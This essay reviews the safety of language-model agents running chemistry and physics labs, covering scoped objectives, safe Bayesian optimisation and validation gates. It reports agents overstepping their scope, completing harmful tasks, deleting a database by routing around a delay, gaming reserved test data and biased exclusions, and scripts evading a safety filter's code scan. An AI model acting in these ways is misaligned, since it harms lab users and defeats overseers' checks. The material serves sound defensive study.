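A protocol can have the right format, units and volumes and still not work. *Stress-testing large language model agents in a robotic chemistry laboratory* reports that agents rarely produce even a workflow that will run. Only 3.3% of 4,608 trials with 45 workstations produced one, and the best system reached 28.1%. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, cites a study in Nature Communications in which agents had to design experiments, operate equipment and analyse results. Their ability to answer questions about the field did not reliably carry over to these tasks.

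PNNL's claim that AutoLabs succeeded on all five test experiments depends on what counts as success. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the robot fully executed only two of the five. The final version's instructions for the first four always loaded onto the hardware, with occasional problems for the fifth, but loading shows only that the machine's software accepted the instructions.

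A protocol can run from start to finish and still rest on a chemical mistake. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a month-long project that combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, a chemistry system from the company Molecule.one. The project sought a new reaction that could run in a single container. The system produced an idea and a detailed plan within three days, then set the conditions for 384 experiments. Chemists adjusted the plan, and a robotic laboratory carried it out.

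The reaction didn't happen as expected. The chemists later found that two ingredients present in nearly all 384 experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the system had detected. One experiment without the problematic ingredient had worked, so the team replaced it and tried again. The reaction succeeded in 37 of the next 96 attempts and six of the seven in the final round.

This was a good outcome for research, and UA.News mentions no injury or damage. But neither the software nor the people who reviewed the plan caught the mistake, and automation repeated it hundreds of times before anyone found it. A chemist working by hand would probably have stopped after the first few failures. If the two ingredients had produced heat or a toxic gas, the same mistake would have been a safety problem.

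### Whether low competence makes agents safer

An agent that can't write a runnable workflow can't spill anything, so low competence does prevent some harm. The protection weakens if the agent may try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of producing an executable workflow, the chance of at least one in 20 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.033)²⁰ ≈ 0.49

If each attempt had an independent 28.1% chance of success, five attempts would give about an 81% chance of at least one success. In practice, failures tend to repeat, so this estimate is probably too high. But laboratory software often returns error messages that help the agent correct its next attempt, as IBM's platform did for ChemCrow, which raises the chance again. A workflow that executes may still be unsafe.

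A laboratory that relies on its agent's low competence to prevent harm could also lose that protection the next time it upgrades the model. In RoboHarm, the least capable model, MolmoAct2 from the research institute Ai2, completed six of the 71 harmful tasks it attempted. Robocurve attributes this to lack of ability, not caution. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 97.

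Greater competence changes which accidents are likely. A weak agent wastes reagents, jams machines and confuses quantities. A stronger one makes fewer of these mistakes, but it can complete a harmful request and find ways of doing things that its supervisor hadn't thought to block. The most dangerous agent may be one that operates equipment well but recognises hazards poorly. The two skills were tested on different models and tasks, so we can't tell from the results how common such agents are, but the results give no reason to assume that the skills improve together.

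### Experiments that go smoothly and mislead

An agent can also damage research even when all the equipment works. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents handle evidence in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, while others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a simulated solution from a limited sample.

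The team labelled each step in the agents' written reasoning by type, such as hypothesis, test or evidence, and recorded how the steps depended on one another. In 68% of the records, the agent got a result and then didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. Only 26% of the records showed the agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it. Agents seldom used several independent tests to check one hypothesis (7%).

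Ignoring evidence may sometimes be harmless, because an agent following a sound procedure can skip a redundant reading without spoiling the result. Agents ignored evidence most often in tasks with a known procedure (82%) and least often in tasks that depended on hypotheses (60%). But success was also unreliable in the harder fields. In two of them, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six repeated runs.

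Better harnesses may not make agents much more successful. Ríos-García and colleagues, who compared only two harnesses, found that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%. In SNARE's coding tests, however, the harness accounted for more of the variation in overstepping than the model did. The two findings are compatible because a harness can restrict what an agent does without improving how it weighs evidence.

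The 68% calls for caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also labelled the reasoning steps. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b, are well behind current models. More fundamentally, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* cites work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others in which models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps still gave correct answers. An agent could therefore have used a result without mentioning it. The 68% would then be too high, but the agent would be no easier to trust, because readers couldn't check its conclusions against its stated reasons.

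*Plausible but Wrong*, a study of agents in astrophysics, found similar failures in finished analyses. The system did well on clearly specified problems, but in stress tests it frequently produced physically inconsistent estimates without flagging them. These errors are harder to notice than a crash, so a plausible but wrong number can end up in a paper or a database.

### How the search for a positive result distorts the data

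Agents need not invent data to produce a misleading result. They can simply be stricter with results that look bad. Every laboratory discards some trials, because a pipette clogs or a detector fails, and an agent that runs a campaign may have to decide which ones. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, gives the relevant identity. For a fixed experiment, and in simplified notation,

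p(y | kept) = p(kept | y) × p(y) / P(kept)

Here *y* is the result, such as a yield, and *p(y)* is how often it would occur if nobody discarded anything. *p(kept | y)* is the chance that the agent keeps a trial with that result, and *P(kept)* is the share of all trials it keeps. If the agent is equally likely to keep every result, these last two terms cancel and the data remain representative. If it is more likely to keep high results, the average of the kept trials is too high.

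Suppose an oxidant gives a yield of 40% in half the wells and 60% in the other half, for a true average of 50%. The agent keeps all the high results but puts half of the low ones down to pipetting errors. It then keeps 75% of the trials, and the average yield becomes

(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 40) / 0.75 ≈ 53.3%

If the agent is this strict only with the oxidant it expects to perform best, that oxidant will appear 3.3 points better than an equally effective one. Each exclusion might look reasonable in the log, and the bias would be visible only in the pattern of exclusions.

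Recording every failed trial as a zero creates the opposite problem, because a reagent that clogs the pipette would look chemically inactive even though the trial did not measure its activity. The review recommends keeping rejected trials on record, reporting separately how many trials the laboratory attempted, accepted and confirmed, and checking a sample chosen without using the agent's acceptance rule.

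Picking the winner adds another bias, even if the agent discards nothing. In the oxidant search, the agent tests each of eight candidates in four wells. Suppose all eight are equally good and the yield in a single well varies randomly, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The average of four wells then has a standard deviation of five points, and the highest of the eight averages will exceed the true yield by about seven points on average. An agent told to find the best oxidant will report that inflated figure unless someone also asks it to retest the winner in fresh wells.

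Repeating an experiment doesn't remove every error. If the liquid handler always delivers too little oxidant, every repeat has the same error. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* notes that under-dispensing, a drifting detector and a real change in the chemistry can offset one another, so the laboratory needs different measurements, such as weighing what the machine dispensed or running a sample with a known result.

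Reserved data are especially easy to spoil. Researchers often set aside part of a dataset, develop their analysis on the rest, and use the reserved part once, at the end, to test whether the analysis works on data not used to develop it. An agent told to improve the analysis has a reason to open the reserved file, because that is the quickest way to learn what will raise the final score. If it then adjusts the analysis to fit the reserved data, the score goes up but no longer measures how well the analysis works on new data.

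The A-Lab had a related problem with the compound that had slipped into its training data, though no language-model agent was involved. With an agent, the leak could be harder to find, because opening a file may change nothing on disk and the agent might have had permission to read the whole folder. Deleting the agent's copy wouldn't help, because the analysis would already reflect the file's contents. The laboratory would have to go back to a version of the analysis from before the agent opened the file, or collect new data for the test.

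## Writing limits into the objective

An agent asked to "find the best oxidant for this reaction" has something to maximise but must guess how hot the mixture may get, whose reagents it may use and when to stop. *Objective scoping* means stating a goal together with its limits. It is probably the easiest safeguard for a laboratory to adopt, but its strength depends on whether anything besides the model's own judgement enforces those limits.

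### The parts of a scoped objective

A scoped objective has seven parts. The table rewrites the oxidant request in this form, with invented details.

| Part | Scoped version of "find the best oxidant" |
|---|---|
| Target | The oxidant, out of eight named ones, that gives the highest yield |
| Metric | Average yield over four wells, with the leading oxidant retested in four fresh wells |
| Allowed materials and ranges | The eight bottles listed by barcode; 20 to 85 °C; at most 0.2 mL of liquid per well |
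| Budget | 120 wells and 24 hours of instrument time |
| Stopping rule | Stop after the retest, or when the wells or the hours run out |
| Forbidden acts | Using reserved bottles or other people's credentials; altering earlier records; discarding a well without logging the reason |
| Cases to refer to a person | An unexpected rise in pressure; a measurement still missing after one retry; any limit that prevents the agent from finishing |

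The retest makes the agent less likely to report a winner whose yield was partly luck. The budget also affects the search, because an agent with few injections left on an analytical instrument has to choose which samples to measure. The last entry may matter most, because it gives a stuck agent something to do other than look for a way around the limit.

Real objectives tend to be shorter. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave their models an "experiment card" for a simulated search. The goal was to make hydrogen from water and light as fast as possible by mixing ten ingredients. The card set one limit, a total volume of 5 mL so that the mixture would fit in the vial, and didn't define a good rate.

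In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) set a tighter objective for an agent working with a physical machine. The agent had to find a mixture of ethanol and a surfactant with a contact angle (the angle at which a droplet's edge meets the surface beneath it) of 65°. It had to proceed in small steps that the operator approved and stop once a measurement fell within one degree of the target. The objective apparently had no rule for failed measurements, which caused trouble later.

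### The objective as a formula

Most of the table fits a standard form:

maximise f(x)

subject to g(x) ≤ 0, x ∈ X, and c(x₁) + … + c(xₙ) ≤ B

Here *x* is one experiment's settings, such as the oxidant and the temperature, and *f(x)* is the yield. The function *g(x)* measures how far the experiment goes over a limit. For a ceiling of 85 °C, *g(x)* is the temperature minus 85, so the experiment breaks the limit when *g(x)* is above zero. *X* is the set of allowed materials and ranges, *c* is the cost of each experiment, and *B* is the budget for all *n* of them.

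Many self-driving laboratories solve such problems by *Bayesian optimisation*. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome of each untried experiment, with an estimate of the uncertainty. It then runs an experiment whose predicted outcome is promising, uncertain or both, and refits the model with the new result.

Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, advise treating known and unknown limits differently. Laboratories should usually remove options that break a known hard limit, such as unsafe temperatures or substrates they don't have, from the search space before the software ranks candidates. When a limit isn't known in advance, such as whether a film will stick to its base, the software can estimate the probability of success and factor it into the ranking.

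The formula covers only the choice of experiment. An agent could satisfy it and still use another group's credentials or overwrite last month's results. Rules about which acts are forbidden and which cases the agent should refer to a person need another form, usually prose.

### A constraint compared with a penalty

Instead of ruling out a setting, a scientist can subtract points for it. In an invented example, a reaction yields 71% at 60 °C, 84% at 80 °C and 91% at 100 °C, and the limit is 85 °C. The agent loses λ points for every degree over the limit. At 100 °C, which is 15 degrees over, its score is 91 − 15λ, while 80 °C scores 84 with no deduction. The agent therefore selects 100 °C whenever

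91 − 15λ > 84, that is, λ < 7/15 ≈ 0.47

A hard constraint removes 100 °C from the candidates, so the agent never selects it, however high the yield.

A chemist who sets λ at 0.5 keeps the agent within the limit here, but only because of these particular yields. If the next oxidant yields 95% at 100 °C and still 84% at 80 °C, the threshold rises to 11/15, or about 0.73, and the agent exceeds the limit. A penalty therefore fails when exceeding the limit raises the yield most, and the chemist has to choose λ before knowing how large that gain will be.

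Penalties suit preferences that a person is willing to trade against other goals. In a flow-chemistry campaign by Möller and colleagues, the operator asked for greener conditions as well as a high yield. The agent wrote its own "green score", which deducted points for catalyst, reagents and light. When the agent pursued both goals, the best yield was 48.5%, at a green score of 82.5. The operator then asked for yield alone, and the best yield rose to 58.8% while the green score fell to 74.4. Using some extra catalyst is a reasonable exchange for a higher yield, but an agent should not be able to exceed a limit on toxic gas for the same gain.

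A penalty can also corrupt the data. In the contact-angle campaign, the program recorded every failed experiment as an angle of 180°, a very bad result. One proposed mixture failed because it contained 60% ethanol and the equipment could reach only about 50%. The program treated the 180° as a real measurement of a high-ethanol mixture, and its next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. It also recorded 180° for two later mixtures whose measurements failed because a lamp had shifted slightly, although they contained 30–36% ethanol, close to the best found so far.

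With the operator's approval, the agent lowered the ceiling to 50%, which turned the penalty into a constraint. It later identified the 180° rule as a mistake and proposed treating failed measurements as missing after up to two retries. The best angle improved from 71.4° to 67.8° but never came within a degree of the 65° target. The agent concluded that the two ingredients probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing them. If success had been the only condition for stopping, the agent would have continued, so an objective also needs a rule for when to stop without success.

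### Leaving a margin for uncertainty

A constraint on the temperature setting doesn't guarantee the temperature in the vial. Suppose that in the invented example the real temperature varies around the setting with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the chemist wants a margin of two standard deviations. The rule becomes

setting + 2 × 4 ≤ 85

The highest permitted setting is now 77 °C, which also excludes 80 °C. Only 60 °C remains, and the yield falls from 84% to 71%.

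The laboratory loses the 13 points because its temperature control is poor. If it can reduce the standard deviation to 2.5 °C, the margin shrinks to 5 °C and 80 °C is allowed again, which recovers them. The chemist could also add 75 °C to the candidates.

A margin of two standard deviations may still be too small for a long campaign. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the temperature exceeds 85 °C in about 2.3% of runs set to 77 °C. Over 50 independent runs, the chance of exceeding it at least once is 1 − 0.977⁵⁰, or roughly two in three. That may be acceptable if the limit protects the yield of a by-product, but not if it prevents an accident in the laboratory.

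### SafeOpt: exploring only where there are grounds for safety

A margin works if the laboratory knows where the danger begins. With a new mixture, nobody may know the temperature at which the pressure becomes too high for the vial, and finding out by trial could burst one. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimisation that tests only settings that the evidence so far suggests are safe.

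SafeOpt needs at least one safe setting to start from. In the original version, the result itself has to stay above a threshold *h*. For each setting *x* already known to be safe, the algorithm calculates ℓ(x), a cautious lower estimate of the result there. It adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

where *d* is the distance between the two settings and *L* is the fastest rate at which the result can change. Within the safe set, the algorithm considers settings that might be the best and settings whose measurement might enlarge the set, and it tests the most uncertain of these.

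The same reasoning works for a quantity that must stay below a limit. In another invented example, a vial can withstand 3.0 bar, the pressure at 60 °C is at most 1.8 bar, and it rises by no more than 0.05 bar per degree. The algorithm can certify temperatures up to 84 °C as safe, because 1.8 + 24 × 0.05 = 3.0. If it then tests 80 °C and finds at most 2.2 bar, it can extend the certified range to 96 °C.

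Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, SafeOpt will test only safe settings and will find nearly the best setting it can reach safely. It cannot reach a better setting on the far side of a dangerous region. In tests on simulated functions, film ratings and recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt rarely made an unsafe choice, while a standard algorithm soon made some. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) presents a later version that allows several safety limits separate from the objective, and demonstrates it on a small flying robot. This version is more useful for chemistry, where the objective may be a high yield and the safety limit a maximum pressure.

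The proof holds only if the algorithm has a safe start, a known *L* and a bound on the unknown function's *norm*, roughly a measure of how sharply and irregularly the function can vary. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive this bound from what they normally know about a system. They also point out that most implementations replace the proper safety margin with a rule of thumb, typically two standard deviations, which loses the guarantee. In their simulations, both problems led to unsafe choices. Setting a very high bound as a precaution doesn't solve this, because the algorithm can then get stuck at its starting point, as the longer paper *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains.

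One proposed repair, from Fiedler and colleagues, bases safety only on *L* and a limit on measurement noise, which engineers can more often justify. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from the data and provides its own guarantee.

Both repairs still require prior knowledge, and chemical results can change abruptly, which violates the assumption that they change gradually. If the mixture in the example begins to decompose at 90 °C, the pressure may rise far faster than 0.05 bar per degree, and the algorithm will have certified 96 °C as safe. A chemist would have to rule out decomposition first. SafeOpt is better suited to tuning a process with known hazards than to discovering the hazards of a new one.

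### Settling for less than the maximum

Some theorists have proposed changing the instruction that tells an agent to maximise its objective, arguing that the most extreme solutions are most likely to break a limit nobody wrote down.

*Satisficing* means accepting an option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon used the word in his 1956 paper *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, which argued that organisms get by on choices that meet their needs and generally don't optimise. Simon was describing behaviour, and satisficing has a weakness as a safety measure because a threshold doesn't restrict how the agent reaches it. If the chemist asks for a yield of at least 80%, the 91% at 100 °C qualifies as well as the 84% at 80 °C. Language-model agents already use satisficing, though. The contact-angle campaign's instruction to stop within one degree of 65° is a satisficing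 rule, and it removes the incentive to keep improving the result.

*Quantilizers*, a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor, introduced *quantilization*. The designer starts with a *base distribution* of ordinary actions and their usual frequencies, such as the plans that competent chemists would write. The agent ranks these actions by expected result and picks at random from the best fraction *q* (the top tenth if *q* is 0.1). No action can then be more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/*q* times the base level. If ordinary plans ruin an instrument once in 10,000 runs, the plans of an agent with *q* at 0.1 will do so at most once in 1,000.

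The main objection to quantilization is that it needs a base distribution that is already very safe. A language model's own plans would be the convenient choice. A developer would generate 100, score them, and pick one at random from the top ten. But if 19% of those plans overstepped, as about 19% of runs did in AuthorizationBench, the bound on the chance of overstepping would be ten times that, or 190%, which guarantees nothing. Developers often generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a similar method that lacks the random choice the guarantee depends on. No published laboratory agent seems to use quantilization.

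*Impact penalties* deduct points for side effects. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, from 2020, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli measure an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. In simplified notation, the agent maximises

R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where *R(a)* is the reward for action *a*, and *Qᵢ* is how well the agent could pursue the *i*-th other goal after taking that action or after doing nothing. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had proposed a related measure in 2018, which penalises making situations unreachable that would otherwise have remained possible. In small simulated worlds, such penalties led agents to avoid irreversible side effects that nobody had listed, for instance by walking round a box when the direct route would have jammed it in a corner.

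Deciding what to count is difficult. Every experiment irreversibly uses up reagents, so a penalty on irreversible change would discourage the work itself unless someone listed the intended changes and exempted them. The penalty also includes λ, which poses the same problem as in the temperature example. Researchers have tested impact penalties mainly on simple agents trained in simulation and don't appear to have applied them to language-model agents in laboratories, which have no ready-made estimates of *Qᵢ*.

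### Limits written in prose

Le Cong, an associate professor at Stanford University and co-founder of LabOS, proposes a sentence for agents' instructions that would cover most of the forbidden acts. The biotechnology magazine GEN quotes it: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Cong would let agents carry out experiments but leave scientists to set the objectives and constraints, manage the risks and interpret the results.

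Cong's rule is attractive because it puts anything the protocol doesn't name off limits, including a reserved bottle that everyone forgot to mention. A list of prohibitions wouldn't cover that bottle, because it includes only what its author foresaw.

No protocol states every step, so an agent that read the rule literally would need approval to open a folder or repeat a failed reading. If it read the rule loosely, it would decide for itself what the protocol implied, which the rule was meant to prevent. The rule also gives no protection if the protocol itself is dangerous. GEN reports no test of the rule.

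There is good evidence that text of this kind changes behaviour. In the coding jobs, for example, one agent's rate of overstepping was 0.0% when its scope was stated and 17.1% when it was not. Cissé and colleagues provide evidence closer to the laboratory with their simulated hydrogen search, built from 1,027 real experiments. They gave the models an "executive order" never to add dyes, explained the reason, and stated that the order overrode anything in the literature. Each run lasted 150 experiments.

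| Model and reasoning effort | Runs that obeyed throughout |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5, high | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, high | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 9 of 10 |
| o3, medium | 2 of 10 |
| o4-mini, medium | 0 of 10 |

The newer models did much better, and today's are newer still, but ten clean runs aren't many. A model that broke the order in a quarter of its runs would produce ten clean ones about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). GPT-5 was less dependable when told not to search the literature, complying throughout in only 10 of 20 runs. The order about dyes came with a reason and a statement of priority, which may explain the difference, though the experiment didn't test this.

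The same study shows why a written instruction does not enforce a limit. The search alternated between a language model and Bayesian optimisation, but the instruction to avoid dyes applied only to the language model. The optimiser could still propose dyes, so a run could count as obedient even if dyes went into the simulated vials. Setting the permitted amount of each dye to zero would have prevented both from using them. Written safety rules also failed to stop PocketOS's agent from deleting the database, and context compaction can remove such rules altogether.

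An agent can also follow written guidance too closely. Cissé and colleagues gave o3 helpful hints, one of which recommended more than 4 mg of the catalyst, when the best amount was exactly 4 mg. The hints sped up the early search, but only two of 20 runs found the best mixture, compared with four of 20 without hints. The team suggests that prompts should perhaps favour general advice over specific numbers. That is sensible for hints, but a safety limit has to be a number, so someone needs to check it before the agent receives it.

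The two cases are compatible. Written instructions lower the rate of overstepping, sometimes to zero in a short test, but the model can still fail to comply each time. A laboratory should therefore build every limit that a program can check into the search space or the instrument software, and repeat it in the instructions so that the agent can take it into account when planning. Limits that a program can't check, such as when to ask for help, still need to be written in the instructions.

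Software can enforce a limit that was badly chosen. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent whose software controls which actions reach an analytical instrument but doesn't check whether an experiment is hazardous. The paper suggests adding a chemical-safety assessment before anyone approves the campaign's limits.

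## Checks between the agent and the instruments

A validation gate can block a bad command regardless of why the model issued it. In most published designs, the model proposes an action, the gate checks it, and a separate service executes it. In *RF Instrument Agent (RFIA)* (2026), which covers radio-frequency test equipment, one layer of software turns a person's request into a structured task, another turns the task into a plan, and only the last layer may contact the instrument. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* uses a similar division, with a list of approved methods.

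The design works only if the agent has no other route to the machine. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion request straight to Railway's systems, so the 48-hour delay on Railway's website did not apply. An agent that holds an instrument's password could bypass a validator in the same way.

Many laboratories connect agents to instruments through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a language model. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and the other major developers had adopted it by 2026, according to *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026). MCP standardises how a model calls a tool, but laboratories still have to write the checks. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a protocol specific to instruments, points out that manufacturers use different commands, data formats and safety conventions, so each laboratory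 builds its own connections. Connecting five agents to 20 instruments this way could take 100 separate links, each with its own gaps, while a shared protocol would need 25.

### One command through six checks

Suppose the agent in the oxidant search submits a command to add 0.15 mL of oxidant 5 to wells A1 to A4 and then heat the plate at 80 °C for six hours.

| Check | Question | What it can miss |
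|---|---|---|
| Form | Does the command have every field, with the right units? | A well-formed command for the wrong bottle |
| Permitted method | Are dispensing and heating on the list of allowed operations? | A harmful combination of allowed operations |
| Numerical range | Is 0.15 mL within the 0.2 mL limit, and 80 °C below 85 °C? | A limit that someone set too high |
| Chemical compatibility | Do the records show a dangerous reaction between oxidant 5 and the rest of the mixture? | A reaction that nobody has recorded |
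| Instrument state | Is the plate in place, the lid closed and the heater free? | A faulty sensor or a mislabelled bottle |
| Hardware interlock | Has the heater reached its cut-off temperature of 95 °C? | Heat that the reaction itself produces |

A program can check form, method and range from the command and a list of rules, so these checks are quick and give the same result every time. They enforce only written rules, which is why a plate with the wrong buffer volume got through the gate in the Ginkgo project. It is useful to separate reading from writing in the list of methods, since reading a temperature is usually harmless and setting one may not be. Berkeley Lab designed Osprey, its agent software for large facilities such as particle accelerators, to identify and constrain commands that write to hardware.

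The state check has to run just before execution, because a heater that was free when the agent submitted its plan may be in use ten minutes later. The interlock is the only one of the six checks that still works if all the software fails.

Most of these are *operational checks*, which test whether an action is permitted. Chemical compatibility is a *hazard check*, which tests whether the experiment is dangerous, so a command can pass every operational check and still cause an explosion. A hazard check requires predicting what a mixture will do, whereas the answer to an operational check can be looked up.

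Papers on scientific software also distinguish between passing software checks and being scientifically valid. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026), which describes an agent for particle-collider simulations, warns that the agent's software checks neither independently validate the science nor isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) distinguishes between a workflow's structural, execution and scientific validity. A scientifically valid experiment can still be dangerous, for example if it bursts a vial.

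### Choosing from a fixed menu

Commands are easier to check if the agent can issue only a few. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes a machine that deposits films one atomic layer at a time. The agent can request only a few operations, and conventional software translates its requests for the program that runs the machine.

*Autonomous Laboratory Agent via Customized Domain-Specific Language Model and Modular AI Interface* (Diao, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, built at the University of Osaka. The system operates a scanning probe microscope, which images atoms by moving a very sharp tip across a surface. A small language model turns a person's request into commands. A fixed program, the text parser, then checks each command's name and arguments against a reference table and orders the commands so that they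 don't conflict.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a scan 1,000 nanometres across, and the system replied that the tip could move only between −350 and 350 nanometres. The language model wrote this refusal itself, without a separate range check. A limit in the parser or the microscope's controller would refuse every such request, whereas the model may let a few through. A laboratory that sees a safe refusal in a demonstration should find out which component produced it.

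*It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to data analysis. Each tool contains one researcher's exact procedure and has a *schema*, a machine-readable list of the inputs it accepts. A call that doesn't match the schema fails before anything runs. The team analysed the same measurements of light from a semiconductor film four times on their own platform and four times with each of three commercial models, to find the exponent that describes how the brightness grows with laser power.

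| System | Exponent over four runs |
|---|---|
| Fixed tool | 1.025 every time |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.001 to 1.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.899 to 1.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No valid result |

The commercial models wrote new analysis code in each run, and GPT-5.5 changed its method as well as its numbers. The comparison covers only one dataset, and it favours the fixed tool because the team had built it for these data and gave the commercial models only a plain request. A tool that gives the same answer every time can also still be wrong. When Adamidis and colleagues interviewed the researcher whose procedure they were copying, seven of her 30 answers contradicted their first version. Without those corrections, the tool would have repeated the same mistakes in every run.

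Adamidis and colleagues also warn that a model that gets an error message will look for another way to produce a result, and that this result may be plausible but wrong. A validation gate's refusal is such a message, so it should list what the agent may do next, and the laboratory should block other ways of getting a result.

Checking commands one at a time can also miss steps that break a limit only when combined. If one step adds 0.15 mL to a well and a later step adds another 0.15 mL, each is within the 0.2 mL limit, but the well receives 0.3 mL. In *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) propose *schema-gated orchestration*, in which nothing runs until a program has validated the whole workflow, including how the steps depend on one another.

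Strickland and colleagues' proposed architecture draws on interviews with 18 experts in industrial research, who wanted to talk to a system freely but also have its computations be repeatable. The team compared 20 existing systems and found none that scored highly on both. Language models from three companies assigned the scores, which largely agreed, though different models can make the same mistakes. Most of the team work for the company Intellegens, which found the interviewees through its own network. The team call testing the architecture the most pressing next step.

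The reviewed systems run computations. This scheme would be harder to apply in a laboratory, where an agent often can't specify its sixth experiment until it has the result of the fifth. The gate would have to validate the plan again after each change, accounting for the liquid already in the wells.

### A gate for code that the agent writes

A menu restricts the agent to operations that someone anticipated. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead let an agent write its own programs for a trapped-ion machine, which holds ions (charged atoms) in a vacuum with electric fields and manipulates them with lasers. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote a series of calibration experiments from short requests and ran them on real ions at Duke University.

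The agent connects only to a program called the safety filter. The filter passes a command on only if it carries a token, which here means a permission for one call with exactly those contents. The agent can't reuse the token or change the script after approval. To issue a token automatically, the filter takes three steps:

1. It scans the script for forbidden code, such as commands to the host computer.
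2. It runs the script in a simulator, which records every frequency, voltage and pulse that the script would send.
3. It compares each of these with the limits that the operator has set for that device.

If a value exceeds its limit, the filter blocks the script. If the simulation gives no clear answer, the script goes to a person. People also decide on the most sensitive actions, such as switching off the field that holds the ions, which would release all of them. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies the atoms is not connected to the agent.

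In this design, the agent can write code freely, but the code runs only if the operations it would send to the hardware pass a filter. Because the filter checks those operations, a longer or cleverer program doesn't get wider permissions.

The team attacked the filter on a second machine, at the University of Maryland, with its control hardware running but no ions in the trap. They used 1,932 scripts and about 250 tests of the filter's internal workings. The filter approved all 631 scripts that represented legitimate calibration work. If it wrongly rejected 0.5% of such scripts, it would approve all 631 only about 4% of the time (0.995⁶³¹), so its false rejection rate for similar work is probably lower. It also blocked the direct attempts to exceed a limit, including those that built up a forbidden value over many loops.

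Some scripts got past the checks, and three gaps remain. The code scan looks for expressions on a forbidden list, so a script can get past it by writing a forbidden operation another way. The simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of every device. And a separate tool that scans the agent's files can run one of them before any review. This last gap is the most worrying because a script doesn't need to be disguised to get through it. Wang and colleagues left it open because closing it would slow the agent's work, and they plan to fix it later.

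They propose replacing the list of forbidden expressions with a list of allowed ones. Every script that evaded the code scan reached a device indirectly, and none of the legitimate scripts did, so an allowed list would probably have stopped the evasions without blocking the legitimate scripts. It might block unfamiliar but legitimate code in future.

The paper is inconsistent about devices for which the operator has set no limits. According to its description of the design, the filter blocks them and refers the script to a person, but according to its summary of the tests, they are out of scope and the filter lets them through. A laboratory that copies the system should first test which of these happens, in case someone connects a new instrument and forgets to set its limits.

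The simulator also can't follow a script that reacts to its own measurements. It always sets the light detector's photon count to zero, so if a script raises a voltage only when the count is high, the simulation never shows the higher voltage. The filter tries to detect and reject such scripts. The agent can still read the results after a script ends and then submit a new script, which is fast enough for calibration and would be fast enough for most chemistry.

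These are all operational checks. Wang and colleagues state that the filter protects hardware and doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense. In one campaign at Duke, the agent kept adjusting the same two settings after the adjustments had stopped helping, and repeatedly declared that it had finished, until an operator redirected it. Those runs could stay within every limit. On this machine a pointless experiment wastes time, but in a chemistry laboratory an explosive mixture can be within every limit of the equipment.

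### Checking whether an experiment is dangerous

The simplest hazard check is a list of dangerous substances. *Safe-SDL* (2026) recounts that ChemCrow refused known controlled chemicals and used the international classification of chemical hazards to warn about explosives or block their synthesis. Lists work well for substances already classified, but they don't cover new compounds, and an entry for a single substance can't show what happens when the agent heats it with something else.

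A language model could assess cases that no list covers, but in LABSHIELD's tests even the best model underestimated the danger in about a third of high-risk tasks. A laboratory could allow such a model to block experiments or refer them to a person, but not to approve them on its own.

This would still produce many false alarms. Suppose one experiment in 1,000 is dangerous, and a checker catches 95% of dangerous experiments but also flags 5% of safe ones. In 1,000 experiments it would raise about 51 alarms, about 50 of them false. The trapped-ion filter avoided this problem because it compared numbers with fixed limits. A hazard check has to make a prediction, so reducing its false alarms usually means missing more real dangers.

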